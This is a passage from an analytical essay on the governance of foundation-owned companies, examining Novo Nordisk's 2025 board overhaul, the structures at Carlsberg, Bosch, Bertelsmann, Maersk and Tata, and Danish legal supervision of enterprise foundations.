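Novo Nordisk's chair, Helge Lund, wanted to keep most of the directors and add a few people with new skills, while the foundation wanted far more change. On October 21, Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that talks between them had failed and called a special shareholders' meeting. Lund, the vice chair Henrik Poulsen and five independent directors would not stand for election. That left only one of the eight directors chosen by shareholders, Kasim Kutay, who runs the foundation's holding company, Novo Holdings.

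The departing board members resigned and were not formally dismissed by the foundation. Sørensen told investors that the resignations were "not of our wish" and that he would have liked more time to prepare. But in his announcement, Lund gave the foundation's majority as a reason for calling the meeting, and his board would have lost any vote. An analyst on the investor call described the move as "a bit of a coup", but Sørensen rejected the word "coup".

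Sørensen accused the old board of reacting too slowly to changes in the American market and letting the company expand too much as growth slowed. "This is a huge failure," he told reporters. According to Quartr's *Novo Nordisk (NOVO) EGM 2025 summary* (2026), the outgoing directors said that since 2020 the company's market value had doubled, sales had risen by 129% and operating profit by 137%. Both accounts can be true, because the shares had risen enormously before falling by two-thirds from their 2024 peak.

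Sørensen said the disagreement was about the speed and scope of the board's renewal, not the company's strategy. Lund told shareholders at the November 14 meeting that it also concerned "governance principles", BNN Bloomberg reported. He presumably meant the arm's-length policy, since the foundation was about to suspend it.

At the meeting, shareholders elected Sørensen as chair and three other new directors, all nominated by the foundation and Novo Holdings. Another candidate, the former Pfizer research chief Mikael Dolsten, had withdrawn shortly before. Novo Nordisk's *Corporate Governance Report 2025* lists only two of the five shareholder-elected directors as independent, fewer than the Danish code for listed companies recommends. The other three held posts at the foundation or Novo Holdings.

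The foundation called Sørensen's double role a temporary exception. In its October announcement, the Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) said he would serve for two to three years, support the new management and find a successor. He gave up a third post, as chair of Novo Holdings, so that he would not lead all three levels of the group. He keeps some influence over Novo Holdings because he still chairs the foundation's nomination committee, which approves the company's directors. He also became chair of the Novo Nordisk committee that looks for new directors. He leaves the room when the foundation's board or nomination committee discusses his position, but he can still help choose the people who will later evaluate him.

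### How other shareholders responded

Norway's sovereign wealth fund, Novo Nordisk's third-largest shareholder, abstained from the vote on the new board and gave no reason. It owned 1.79% of the company, worth $5.54 billion, according to Reuters' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote* (2025). That stake carried only about 0.6% of the votes. Bloomberg's *Norway wealth fund critical of Novo board shakeup* (2025) reported that the California State Teachers' Retirement System planned to vote against the new board.

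Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which advises large investors on how to vote, recommended abstaining, according to Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote*. Asianet Newsable reported that ISS and large minority shareholders were worried about governance and transparency.

The new directors received over 90% of the vote, according to Reuters' *Novo Nordisk chair touts OTC future for Wegovy as top investor tightens grip* (2025). That is weak evidence of what other shareholders wanted, because it depends on how many of them voted. If all of them had voted, the directors would have needed more than half of the votes outside the foundation to reach 90%. But if the other shareholders cast only a third of their votes, the foundation's votes alone would have exceeded 90% of the total.

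Some investors accepted the change because they thought the old board had done badly. Markus Manns, a portfolio manager at Union Investment, told Fick and Gronholt-Pedersen that shareholders "might accept this deficit temporarily". He listed several of Novo's mistakes in the United States, including launching Wegovy without enough factory capacity. Mikael Bak, the head of the Danish Shareholders' Association, wanted an independent chair within 18 months, by April 2027. Sørensen's timetable runs to at least November 2027.

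Minority shareholders had relied on a policy that the foundation could suspend whenever it chose. They had bought shares with few votes, so they had no right to expect control. But they may well have expected directors who would put all shareholders' interests first. For four months, most of the directors they could vote on came from the foundation's side. Sørensen promised to look after every shareholder, but minority shareholders could not enforce that promise by voting.

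### The annual meeting and the results of 2026

On March 26, 2026, shareholders re-elected Sørensen and added three directors: Helena Saxon, Jan van de Winkel and Ramona Sequeira. Novo Nordisk (2026) also announced that Poul Weihrauch would join as an observer, with the aim of electing him in 2027. The company had promised to restore an independent majority among the directors elected by shareholders. If all three newcomers count as independent, five of those eight directors are now independent.

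The foundation seems to have kept its promise about the board's membership fairly quickly, but it has not ended the double chairmanship. After the meeting, Sørensen rejected investors' calls to move into other diseases. Bloomberg's *Novo Says Priority Is Obesity Despite Investor Calls to Expand* (2026) quotes him as wanting first to get "back on a par" with Eli Lilly.

Results improved later in the year. In the third quarter, adjusted operating profit rose 27% to DKK 31.7 billion and sales rose 4%, both at constant exchange rates, according to trend's *Starke Wegovy-Nachfrage beschert Novo Nordisk Gewinnsprung* (2026). A new Wegovy pill brought in about DKK 5.4 billion. The company now expects 2026 sales and adjusted operating profit to be within 2% of the previous year's, after earlier warning that they could fall by up to 6%. Its shares rose 4.5% on the news, according to Morningstar's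 *Novo Nordisk Lifts Outlook as Rollout of Wegovy Weight-Loss Pill Continues* (2026).

The adjusted figure leaves out DKK 8.7 billion of write-downs, about half on the experimental drug ziltivekimab and the rest on manufacturing. With these included, operating profit fell 9%, according to the summary published with Novo Nordisk's *Novo raises full-year outlook on continued GLP-1 momentum*.

The old board had already appointed Doustdar, and he announced the job cuts while it was still in office, so the recovery does not prove that the foundation was right. Sørensen himself said that the two sides agreed on strategy. The new board may have helped Doustdar act faster, but nobody can tell how the company would have done under Lund's slower renewal.

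### Independent owner or former management?

In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation pressed for a quick change of chief executive and then forced out most of the board, even though this upset investors. This went against the pessimistic theory that foundations leave weak managers alone. *Otte udskiftninger på to år* (Jeppesen and Vestergaard, 2026) reports that eight members of executive management left or announced their departure between spring 2025 and November 2026. Rajesh Kumar, an analyst at HSBC, thought the foundation was behaving much like an activist investor.

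This is good evidence that the people running Novo Nordisk in early 2025 had not captured the foundation that owns it. But the foundation took some time to act. It already had Kutay on the company's board and regular meetings with its chair, so it should have known about the trouble in the United States before the share price halved.

The foundation could be independent of Jørgensen and Lund without being independent of management in general. Sørensen ran the company for sixteen years, and two years after leaving he was chairing its owner. He now chairs both the company and the foundation that is supposed to judge it. Before November 2025, the foundation's chair could press to replace the company's chair for performing badly, but now Sørensen would have to press for his own replacement.

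That leaves the foundation's other directors to hold Sørensen to account. Four of the ten count as independent, so they can't replace him without support from the rest. Three others work for the Novo companies, usually two of them for Novo Nordisk, where he chairs the board. An employee who votes against the company's chair takes a risk that an outside director doesn't.

Still, Sørensen's career alone doesn't show capture. The foundation reserves seats for people who have worked in the group, and without someone like him, the foundation might not have known enough to challenge the board. His own successor was also removed and much of the executive team left, which is hard to see as a way of protecting managers.

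A former chief executive could still use his position to defend his own past decisions or promote people he trusts. Doustdar's long career at the company and Sørensen's refusal to diversify are consistent with this. They are also consistent with Sørensen simply thinking Doustdar is the best candidate and the company should fix its main business first.

Later events should make it easier to choose between these readings. If Sørensen hands over to an independent chair by November 2028, that will support the foundation's account of a short rescue. A longer stay, or a successor from his old management team, would count against it. Another test will be whether the foundation replaces Doustdar if results are poor. An independent owner would be as ready to do so as it was to replace Jørgensen, but Sørensen has publicly backed Doustdar and would find it harder.

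We also don't know who started the intervention. If the foundation's independent directors had lost patience and asked Sørensen to step in, he was carrying out their decision. But if he proposed it and they merely agreed, the foundation depends heavily on one man. The foundation publicly attributed the decision to the whole board, but we would expect it to do so in either case.

For now, there is stronger evidence that the foundation stood up to the company's 2025 managers than that former managers have captured it. But having one person chair both the foundation and the company has weakened the main safeguard against such capture, and good quarterly results don't restore it.

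### Mission or share price?

Under its charter, the foundation provides a stable basis for the companies and supports medical research, diabetes care at research hospitals in Denmark, and other scientific, humanitarian and social causes. In public, the two sides argued about competition in the American market and how quickly to replace directors, and neither accused the other of neglecting any of the causes the foundation supports.

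The share price probably made the foundation act sooner, but a foundation that can't sell its shares loses little from a low price unless the company's earnings and dividends also fall. Novo Nordisk's dividend rose from DKK 11.40 a share for 2024 to DKK 11.70 for 2025, or about DKK 14.6 billion on the shares that Novo Holdings owns. The foundation therefore acted before its income from the company had fallen.

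The two boards are best described as disagreeing about how to carry out a shared purpose. A drug company that keeps losing customers to a rival can't provide a stable basis for research or pay for grants indefinitely. Under the income-generating model, commercial success is part of the foundation's job, so concern about profits isn't a sign of mission drift.

For the same reason, the dispute doesn't show what the foundation would do if profit and mission conflicted. The restructuring came closest to such a conflict, because it closed entire research divisions and the foundation's charter requires it to support the company's research. But Lund and Sørensen both backed the plan, and cutting some research may have been the best way to pay for the rest.

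### A foundation run by scholars

The brewer J.C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters appoints the foundation's directors from among its own members, so scholars are in charge of the company's controlling owner.

The Academy appoints the foundation's board, which keeps a chair from filling it with allies. A retired chief executive of Carlsberg is also very unlikely to lead the foundation, since few brewery managers are members of the Academy. The Academy also has no obvious reason to protect the company's executives.

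But the rule does not stop the foundation's directors from taking over the company's board. For almost a decade from 2012, the physicist Flemming Besenbacher chaired both the Carlsberg Foundation and Carlsberg. The two posts went to different people in 2022. The foundation therefore keeps its present distance from Carlsberg by choice, much as Novo Nordisk's foundation did before 2025.

Majken Schultz, the Carlsberg Foundation's chair, intends to stick to that choice. In June 2026, she said the Novo Nordisk case had confirmed that her foundation should go in the opposite direction (Kongskov 2026, *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk*). Asked about Sørensen's move, she said she would never do it. Schultz was defending her own foundation's approach, and it is easier to say this when the company isn't in a crisis like Novo Nordisk's.

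The main drawback of outside appointment is a lack of business knowledge. A board of scholars may be free of former managers' influence, but it may depend more on the current managers for information. For example, Carlsberg's managers might tell the foundation that sales in one country have fallen because of a temporary tax. A former brewery executive might know that rival brewers' sales there haven't fallen. A historian and a chemist would have to take the managers' word for it or pay someone to check.

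Schultz seems aware of this problem. She said her board must understand the market and have the right advisers ready in case of a crisis, and that Carlsberg should know in advance about any "red lines" the foundation has. Advisers can fill some of the gap, but the board still has to notice that something is wrong before it asks for advice. Hansmann and Thomsen found, on thin evidence, that Danish companies did best with one or two shared directors, which fits the idea that some contact is useful.

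An outside appointer may also have interests of its own. The Carlsberg Foundation pays for scientific research, and the Academy's members are researchers. If they influenced the board for their own benefit, they would probably want larger grants and higher dividends, even if the brewery needed the money. This is less dangerous than letting managers choose their own owner, because research is one of the foundation's purposes. The danger depends largely on who the outsider is. In Italy, for example, local politicians dominate the boards of banking foundations.

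The Novo Nordisk Foundation reserves board seats for scientists, former group employees and independent business people, to bring both scientific and business knowledge to the board. The mix is sensible, but the board chooses who fills the seats. A founder could instead let an outside body choose the directors and require that some of them have run a business.

### The Danish debate after Novo Nordisk

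Kasper Meisner Nielsen, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, warned in Kongskov's article that the case could damage international investors' view of listed companies with Danish foundation owners. If so, Novo Nordisk's dispute may make it harder for other foundations' companies to raise money.

Former Novo Nordisk executives are moving to Lundbeck, another foundation-owned drug company, and to the foundation that controls it. Jørgensen will become Lundbeck's chair and expects to take up the post formally in 2027 (Jæger, 2026, *Tidligere Novo-direktør lander ny post*). Karsten Munk Knudsen, who is leaving as Novo Nordisk's finance chief after 27 years at the company, will run the Lundbeck Foundation from January 1 (B.T., 2026, *Afgående Novo-direktør skal lede Lundbeckfonden*). Knudsen will therefore have to help judge a company chaired by his former boss. He may do this well, and both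 men know the drug industry. But in a small country, people on different boards may have worked together for decades, and a count of shared directors would not show that.

At least one founder's family still favours the model despite the dispute. In September 2026, Niels Peter Louis-Hansen announced that he would put his stake in Coloplast, a Danish maker of medical devices, into a new foundation. Ferslev (2026), in *Louis-Hansen satser på fondsmodellen i skyggen af Novo*, welcomes the plan because few people now set up such foundations, but warns that it carries risks. She recalls that the head of a large Danish foundation once described making decisions as having long conversations with a dead person, which is close to what Hansmann and Thomsen mean by virtual ownership. Louis-Hansen can still decide who will appoint the directors, who will then try to work out what he would have wanted.

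## Bosch and other cases of family and executive influence

At Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg, the foundation that votes the shares also receives the dividends on them. Bosch, the German maker of car parts, power tools and heating systems, splits these roles. A charity gets nearly all the dividends, and a small partnership of business people has nearly all the votes.

### A charity without votes

Robert Bosch founded the company in Stuttgart in 1886 and died in 1942. It has no listed shares, employs about 413,000 people and had sales of €91 billion in 2025. Bosch (2026) reports this division of capital and votes:

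| Holder | Share of capital | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Bosch Stiftung, the charity | 94% | None |
| Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, the partnership | Almost none | 93% |
| Bosch family | 5%, through a nonprofit company | 7% |
| Bosch itself | 1% | None |

Germans call this kind of arrangement a *Doppelstiftung*, or double foundation, although neither of the two main holders is legally a foundation. The charity is a limited company, and the Industrietreuhand, or "industrial trust", is a limited partnership.

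The charity transferred the votes on its shares to the partnership. Robert Bosch Stiftung's *The Bosch Constitution* explains that a charity should not run a business, and that the separation lets it serve the common good "without thereby questioning the company's own business practices as such". Hans Merkle wrote those words in 1972, while he was running Bosch. A chief executive would naturally like an owner who doesn't question the company's practices, but questioning them is part of an owner's job. Bosch states that the charity has no influence over the group's strategy and that the partnership acts as the owner in business matters, so that job belongs to the partnership alone. The founder's will gives the partnership the task of protecting the company's long-term existence and, above all, its financial independence.

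In December 2020, the Bosch family announced that it would transfer almost all of its stake, about 7.4% of the company's capital, to two nonprofit bodies, according to the Robert Bosch Stiftung (2020). It kept around 7% of the votes but only 0.001% of the capital. If Bosch paid €100 million in dividends, the family's own shares would earn €1,000.

So nobody who votes at Bosch has much to gain from a dividend. Neither the partners nor the family can enrich themselves by draining the company, but the voters also have no financial reason to pay the charity. *Foundation-owned firms in Germany*, a doctoral dissertation by Hosseini-Görge (2018), quotes a director at a company with this structure who approved of the separation: "The person who decides on the dividend has no interest in dividends". Tax law gives the voters a further reason to keep money in the business, since a German charity has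 to spend its income promptly and can't save it for a year when the company needs capital. Draheim and Franke found that Bosch paid out about 3% of its net income, as we would expect from these incentives.

### Who has Bosch's votes

The partnership's managing partner is Stefan Asenkerschbaumer. Bloomberg's *Bosch picks Hartung as new CEO to tackle industry transformation* (2021) describes him as Bosch's long-time chief financial officer. Since January 2022 he has also chaired Bosch's supervisory board, which oversees its managers. Bosch announced at the time that he was taking over both posts from Franz Fehrenbach, a former chief executive who was retiring after nearly 47 years with the company.

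Serving executives can also be partners. Stefan Hartung left the partnership when he stepped down as chief executive in June 2026. His successor, Christian Fischer, was already a limited partner while he was Hartung's deputy, according to Bosch. Both men therefore belonged to the body that controls the company while they were managing it.

Some partners come from other companies. Gerd Chrzanowski, who runs the retailer Schwarz Group, left the partnership in March 2026, and Alexander Birken, who chairs the supervisory board of the retailer Otto Group, replaced him. Bosch's 2026 announcements name five people who were partners during the year, of whom three are current or former Bosch executives and two are outsiders. The announcements cover only the managing partner and changes in the partnership, so they don't establish whether insiders have a majority.

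The announcement of Birken's appointment mentions no vote by the charity or by any outside body. Judging by Hosseini-Görge's interviews, it is normal in companies of this kind for the members of the vote-holding body to choose new members themselves. One expert interviewed praised a body whose members are vain enough to elect only "their own peers". Choosing its own members makes the partnership much like a self-appointing foundation board, even though it has partners.

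Chrzanowski left because Bosch and the Schwarz Group increasingly do business in the same fields, and both sides wanted to avoid a possible conflict of interest. That was a sensible precaution, but Bosch's structure allows a more obvious conflict by letting the chief executive help control the votes in his own company.

### Does the design prevent capture?

For a dissertation, Hosseini-Görge interviewed 16 people about double foundations. Three worked in companies or foundations with this structure, seven worked in other foundation-owned firms or their foundations, and six were outside experts. Hosseini-Görge concludes that current or former managers usually fill the vote-holding body, so management partly controls itself.

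Founders accepted this partly to spare the company from quarrels among their heirs, and partly because they doubted that people who run charities could judge a business. One charity's chief executive agreed, saying his organization lacked the competence to discuss corporate strategy. The structure also deters takeovers, because a bidder who bought the charity's shares would get no votes, and one who somehow acquired the votes would get almost no profit.

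The charity still has some informal influence. Its directors may have worked alongside the company's managers for decades, and employees like the idea that profits go to good causes. In a serious dispute over dividends, the charity could appeal to the press or the workforce. However, a public fight could damage the company that provides the charity's income, so the charity would rarely want to start one. Hosseini-Görge recommends a guaranteed minimum dividend and detailed rules for replacing members of both bodies.

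The people interviewed said the arrangement works well. One charity's chief executive reported that managers measure themselves against their toughest rivals, and another could not recall any conflict over dividends. But most of the interviewees owed their positions to foundation-owned firms, and a charity may raise no objections either because it is satisfied or because it has stopped expecting more.

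Bosch's design protects well against outside investors and against a family that wants to take money out, but much less well against managers. A former executive normally leads both the owner and the supervisory board at Bosch, whereas at Novo Nordisk a former chief executive's return as the company's chair was a temporary exception to the foundation's policy. Managers who captured such an owner would gain little from dividends, but they could protect their jobs, choose their successors and avoid awkward questions about past decisions.

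### The job cuts as a test

Bosch has announced repeated rounds of job cuts since late 2023, mostly in the division that supplies carmakers. In November 2024, it said it would cut 5,500 jobs and reduce the hours and pay of 450 other employees (Fortune, 2024). By June 2026, the planned cuts came to 18,500 jobs, including 13,000 in the car parts division, according to TTNews' *Bosch CEO Stefan Hartung to Step Down July 1*. The 18,500 jobs are about 4.5% of the group's worldwide workforce.

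More job cuts followed in the autumn. Bosch plans to cut 900 jobs in Nuremberg by the end of 2029, roughly half of the plant's workforce, and the union IG Metall fears that the site could then close (Evertiq's *Bosch to cut 900 jobs at Nuremberg plant* (2026)). It also plans to cut about 750 jobs in Abstatt, where the works council complained that cost cutting was becoming an end in itself (Schwarzwälder Bote's *Bosch-Betriebsrat in Abstatt* (2026)). Bosch plans to move about 62,500 employees into new subsidiaries as well. It intends to keep their working conditions the same, but in early November it was still unclear whether collective wage agreements would bind the new companies (Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Sorgen wegen Konzernumbau* (2026)).

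Frank Sell, who represents about 74,000 German employees of the car parts division, spoke in September of "so much anger and so much frustration" in the workforce (Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Bosch-Betriebsrat* (2026)). He complained mainly about politicians, who he said had promised to fight for jobs but had not saved one.

These cuts are evidence against capture by employees. Draheim and Franke suggest that employees gain influence over a company when its owners are weak. An owner controlled by employees would have resisted cuts on this scale. The partnership put the company's finances first, as the founder's will required. Carmakers were buying fewer parts than expected, Chinese rivals were cheaper, and Bosch's profit slumped in 2025.

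We can learn much less about managers from the cuts. An independent owner would probably have approved them, but so would retired executives who wanted to help their former colleagues. To tell the two apart, we would need a case where the managers' interests conflicted with the company's.

Hartung's departure might be such a case. He left only eight months after Bosch had renewed his contract for five years, which surprised outsiders, according to More and Orusov's *Bosch names Christian Fischer as CEO in unexpected leadership change*. Bosch says he asked to go, "in close consultation and agreement with the shareholders". If the other partners pushed him out, they were willing to discipline one of their own members. But he may have wanted to leave, since Bosch says he is turning to social commitments and other business outside the group.

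The choice of Fischer could become a better test. While Bosch was cutting jobs, he led its purchase of a heating and air-conditioning business from Johnson Controls and Hitachi, the largest acquisition in its history. The purchase may be a good way to depend less on combustion engines, but it is also the sort that agency theorists warn about. If the business disappoints, Fischer's fellow partners will have to decide whether to hold him responsible for a deal made under their control.

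### What family involvement does to profits

Bosch's founder left a structure in which his relatives have a minor role, but two German studies suggest that companies may do better when relatives have a larger one. Hosseini-Görge identified 372 foundation-owned firms in Germany and found complete accounts from 2006 to 2016 for 142 of them. Many of the rest were small enough to be exempt from publishing an income statement. *Performance of foundation-owned firms in Germany* (Block, Jarchow and colleagues, *Journal of Family Business Strategy*, 2020) covers 136 firms from the same list. Hosseini-Görge co-wrote this second study, which is a revised version of the first and so doesn't independently confirm it.

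Both studies compare foundation-owned firms with one another. In the 2020 sample, 106 firms had a charitable foundation as an owner and 30 had a family foundation, whose main purpose is to support the founder's relatives. The founding family was involved in 28 firms. The dissertation counted only relatives in management, while the 2020 study also counted those on the supervisory board.

The estimates below are differences in return on assets, in percentage points, after allowing for such things as size, age, debt, growth and industry.

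| Comparison | Hosseini-Görge, main estimate | Hosseini-Görge, median regression | Block and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charitable foundation instead of a family foundation | −2.5 | −1.5 (not significant) | −3.0 |
| Founding family involved in the company | +2.6 | +1.4 (not significant) | +2.5 (weakly significant) |

The estimated benefit of family involvement falls by almost half when Hosseini-Görge uses a median regression, which gives less weight to a few unusually good or bad firms. A handful of very profitable firms therefore probably account for much of the effect. In the 2020 study, the standard error implies that the 95% confidence interval for the benefit runs from about zero to 5 points. That study also found no effect of family involvement on profit as a share of sales.

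Block and colleagues explain the results with the agency argument that relatives watch managers more closely, and add that many relatives know the business. Directors of charitable foundations often come from the nonprofit world and may not know what to look for when overseeing managers. In an ordinary family firm, an incompetent son or daughter may still get a senior job, but a foundation can refuse to appoint them.

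These explanations are plausible, but the differences between the companies may predate the foundations. A founder with capable children may set up a family foundation and let them stay in the company, while one with a struggling business and no suitable heir may give the business to charity. Block and colleagues concede that they can't separate this selection from the effect of the foundation itself. None of the 28 families joined or left during the eleven years, so they could not compare a company before and after its family became involved.

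Both studies also count a firm as foundation-owned if a foundation has any stake in it, although the average stake was 64%. The 2020 sample includes no company owned by both a charitable and a family foundation, so it offers little evidence about double foundations. Schröder and Thomsen found the opposite pattern among listed firms from many countries, where firms owned by charitable foundations had higher profit margins.

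Hosseini-Görge nevertheless advises founders who care mainly about profit to choose a family foundation. The evidence is too weak to support this advice, but it fits Hansmann and Thomsen's finding that Danish companies earned more when a relative of the founder sat on the foundation's board. Together, the studies give some reason to doubt that families usually harm these companies. None of them measured whether a charity received what its charter promised.

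### Bertelsmann, Maersk and Tata

A family can have influence through the company's management, the body that votes the shares, or both. Hosseini-Görge's dissertation sorts German firms by these two routes and places Bertelsmann, the media group, among those most like an ordinary family firm. It puts Bosch in a group where the family dominates the foundation but not the management. This overstates the Bosch family's power, since the family has only 7% of the votes.

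Bertelsmann separates capital from votes much as Bosch does. Foundations, chiefly the charitable Bertelsmann Stiftung, own about four-fifths of the capital, and the Mohn family owns the rest. A separate company, Bertelsmann Verwaltungsgesellschaft, controls the votes. The important difference from Bosch is that the Mohns have seats in this company, on the supervisory board and in management. They also receive dividends on their fifth of the capital, which gives them a reason, one Bosch's partners lack, to supervise managers. But their seats also let them decide how much to pay themselves and the charity. Because both receive the same dividend per share, the family can't easily favor itself through dividends, though it could through salaries, appointments and contracts.

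At A.P. Møller-Maersk, the Danish shipping group, the founder's descendants lead the foundation that controls the company. A.P. Møller set up the foundation in 1953, and through a holding company it has a little over 40% of the capital and just over half the votes. In 2022, his great-grandson Robert Mærsk Uggla, who was also chief executive of the holding company, became chair of the shipping company. His mother, Ane Mærsk Mc-Kinney Uggla, chaired the foundation. The family could not sell the foundation's shares and keep the money, so its position depends on the posts its members hold rather than on ownership. But a foundation's board would need unusual independence to dismiss its chair's son.

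The Tata Trusts, a group of Indian charities, own about two-thirds of Tata Sons, the holding company of the Tata group. The two largest trusts originated with the sons of the group's founder, Jamsetji Tata. Tata Sons' articles allow these two trusts to nominate a third of its directors, and important decisions need the support of a majority of those nominees. The trusts therefore have a veto over important board decisions as well as their votes as shareholders.

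| Company | Who appoints those in control | Who votes | Who receives dividends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch | The partners, apparently, choose new partners | Partnership 93%, family 7% | Almost entirely nonprofit bodies |
| Bertelsmann | A separate company in which the family has seats | That same company | Foundations about 80%, family about 20% |
| A.P. Møller-Maersk | The foundation, through its holding company | Foundation, just over half | Foundation over 40%, other shareholders the rest |
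| Tata Sons | Trustees, who choose one another | Trusts, about two-thirds | Trusts about two-thirds, other shareholders the rest |

Ratan Tata, who had run the group for two decades, chaired the main trusts until he died in October 2024. The trustees then elected his half-brother, Noel Tata, as chair. In September 2025, they split over who should represent them on the board of Tata Sons. Four trustees had complained that the trusts' nominees on the board told them too little about the company. They opposed another term for one nominee, Vijay Singh, and wanted Mehli Mistry, who was one of the four, to join the board. Noel Tata and another trustee, Venu Srinivasan, supported Singh and blocked Mistry. The following month, Noel Tata, Srinivasan and Singh voted against renewing Mistry's term as a trustee, and he left. Noel Tata's son Neville joined one of the two main trusts in November.

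The quarrel is better evidence about self-appointing boards than about families. The sequence looks like a family increasing its control, but Noel Tata could not have removed Mistry without Srinivasan and Singh, who are not Tatas. Nobody outside the trusts could decide which side was serving the charities, and whichever side controlled renewals could reduce the other's numbers. When a trustee loses his seat after opposing the chair, the others have reason to fear the same. The trustees were at least taking an interest in the company, since they fought over what their nominees told them.

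### When family influence is capture

The Bosch family's 7% of the votes and the Mohns' seats are part of structures that their companies' founders or later owners designed, so they don't amount to capture. Hosseini-Görge notes that German law also lets a charitable foundation spend up to a third of its income on the founder's family.

Family influence overrides the charter when relatives get seats, jobs or money that the charter reserves for others. The founder of Playmobil, the German toy maker, left the company to a foundation because he feared that his son would change it too much. If the foundation's directors later put the son in charge as a favor to the family, they would defeat the founder's purpose even if profits rose.

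Many cases are harder, because a charter may allow relatives to serve without saying how much power they should have. At Maersk and Tata, a relative's election as chair doesn't by itself show whether the family has too much power. It would help to know whether the board considered outsiders, whether relatives left the room when it evaluated a family member, and whether it has ever turned a relative down. A family that has led a foundation for generations may be carrying out the founder's wishes, but the foundation's directors can show this only if they remain free to choose someone else.

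## Legal supervision and how often it is used

Shareholders who think the directors are stealing from their company can vote them out or sue them. A foundation has no shareholders, and in Denmark private parties generally can't sue its board for managing badly. If managers, relatives or the directors themselves capture the board, a public authority usually has to intervene.

### What Danish law asks of a foundation's board

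*Et rids over udviklingen i de civil- og skatteretlige regler* (Feldthusen, 2026) traces public supervision of Danish foundations to two acts that took effect on January 1, 1985. The definition in the act on enterprise foundations (Lovtidende, *Lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde*) requires a management independent of the founder to control the foundation's assets. Founders can still sit on the board, and some have chaired their own foundations for decades.

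Eisenberg (2026) reported in *Fonde får friere tøjler* on September 6 that Parliament had revised the act and that the changes would take effect that month. The business minister, Lidegaard (2026), said in *Skriftlig fremsættelse* that their main purpose was to lighten the burdens on foundations.

Under the bill that Lidegaard introduced in June, Folketinget's *Forslag til lov om ændring af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde* (2026), a board needs permission from the Danish Business Authority (Erhvervsstyrelsen) to change its charter, even if the charter lets the board change it alone. Until now, a change of purpose also needed the consent of the Department of Civil Affairs, as an extra protection for the founder's wishes. The bill removes that step. The ministry argued that the Business Authority already weighs the founder's intentions against the business reasons for a change, and that one approval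 is quicker than two.

The Authority closes only about a dozen change-of-purpose cases a year, so the reform saves little work. It also removes a second opinion on the decisions a dead founder would care about most. Under the bill, the Authority can allow a new purpose if the old one is impossible or difficult to follow, or has become inappropriate. A board too attached to its company might argue that a clause requiring large grants has become inappropriate because rivals are investing more, and the Authority alone would have to argue the founder's side.

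The bill gives more protection to outsiders with rights under the charter. The Authority can't normally change those rights without the outsider's consent. This protection presumably covers the Royal Danish Academy's right to appoint the Carlsberg Foundation's board.

Directors set their own pay, but the law limits it to what is usual for the work and what the foundation can afford. The Authority can't approve fees in advance but can cut them afterwards, Steffensen explains in *Nyeste lovgivning på fondsområdet*, a presentation for the accounting firm PwC. Under the Authority's 2025 guidance, an ordinary dinner at the annual accounts meeting is an administrative cost, but an exclusive dinner or a business trip with a spouse is probably an unlawful payment.

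The bill also tightens the rules on conflicts of interest. Directors must stay out of decisions on their own contracts with the foundation. The full board has to approve such contracts at a meeting, make sure the terms match the market, and attach the contracts to the minutes. The foundation must also disclose dealings with a much wider range of people and firms. If it hires a building firm run by a director's brother, it has to report the amount even if the price was fair, but, as Steffensen points out, it doesn't have to name him. A PwC partner told Eisenberg that the new disclosure rule could cause confusion and needless bureaucracy.

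Auditors must report significant breaches of the law or the charter to the Authority immediately. Many had thought they didn't have to report a breach if the foundation quickly corrected it, but the bill ends that exception. This may be one of the bill's more useful changes, because an auditor sees the accounts every year and the Authority seldom looks at them closely.

Under the bill, directors are expected to resign if they are bankrupt, no longer meet the charter's requirements, have behaved in a way that makes them unworthy of the post, or have proved unfit for it. The Authority can remove those who don't resign, but the bill does not list poor business results as a ground for removal.

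### Advice that boards can decline

Danish foundations also have a governance code, *Anbefalinger for god Fondsledelse*, which works by "comply or explain". *Recommendations on Professional Foundations Management*, by the Danish law firm HjulmandKaptain, describes what this means in practice. A board can depart from a recommendation without breaking any rule, but it must explain why and what it does instead. If the reasons look poor, the Authority may ask questions, but it can order a change only if it has other legal grounds.

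The code advises against having a majority of a foundation's directors also sit on its subsidiary's board. This advice appears in the version that Bygningsfonden Den Blå Planet, a foundation connected with Denmark's national aquarium, used for its own statement. According to *Justerede anbefalinger for god fondsledelse 2025*, the revised code also recommends that at least a third of directors be independent. The article reports overall compliance of 85% in 2024, with the highest rates among large foundations.

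The 85% figure is weak evidence about capture because it covers the whole code, including easy recommendations such as publishing each director's age and other posts. A foundation could follow all the easy ones and still have the same people on both boards. Even full compliance leaves a lot of room for overlap between the boards. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, for example, could satisfy both recommendations while its chair also chairs the company.

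### The record of interventions

Denmark had 1,447 registered enterprise foundations at the end of 2025, according to the Danish Business Authority's (Erhvervsstyrelsen) *Årsberetning 2025* (2026). Supervision depends mainly on foundations asking for permission when they need it. The Authority closed 1,754 foundation cases that year, but more than half only involved registering a new director or auditor. Software also checks whether each annual report includes the required notes on directors' pay, governance and grants.

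The Authority opens far fewer investigations on its own initiative, and the number has fallen sharply:

| Checks opened | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations that looked risky | 82 | 66 | 32 |
| Foundations picked to examine one theme | 209 | 48 | 0 |
| Total | 291 | 114 | 32 |

The themed checks vary with the topics the Authority chooses, so their disappearance in 2025 may be temporary. But checks on risky foundations also fell by more than half, to 32 in 2025, which covered at most about 2% of foundations.

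It's harder to say how often these checks lead to action. The Authority counts the orders and reprimands it issues in its work on money laundering (297 in 2025), but its tables on foundations give no such figure and don't count dismissals. When Hansmann and Thomsen write that the regulators have intervened only "on rare occasions", they are referring to cuts in board fees. Individual decisions give a better idea of what supervision can do.

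A decision by Erhvervsstyrelsen (2017) concerned a businessman who set up a foundation in 1984 and chaired it until he died in January 2016. The foundation held all the voting shares in a company that by then owned a single building, and he held the nonvoting shares. In 2014 and 2015, the foundation gave the company DKK 350,000, and the company paid him the same amount in dividends. It also paid half the rent on his apartment. After his death, the woman who had lived there with him joined the foundation's board. She received a grant of DKK 238,000, a loan and the same help with the rent.

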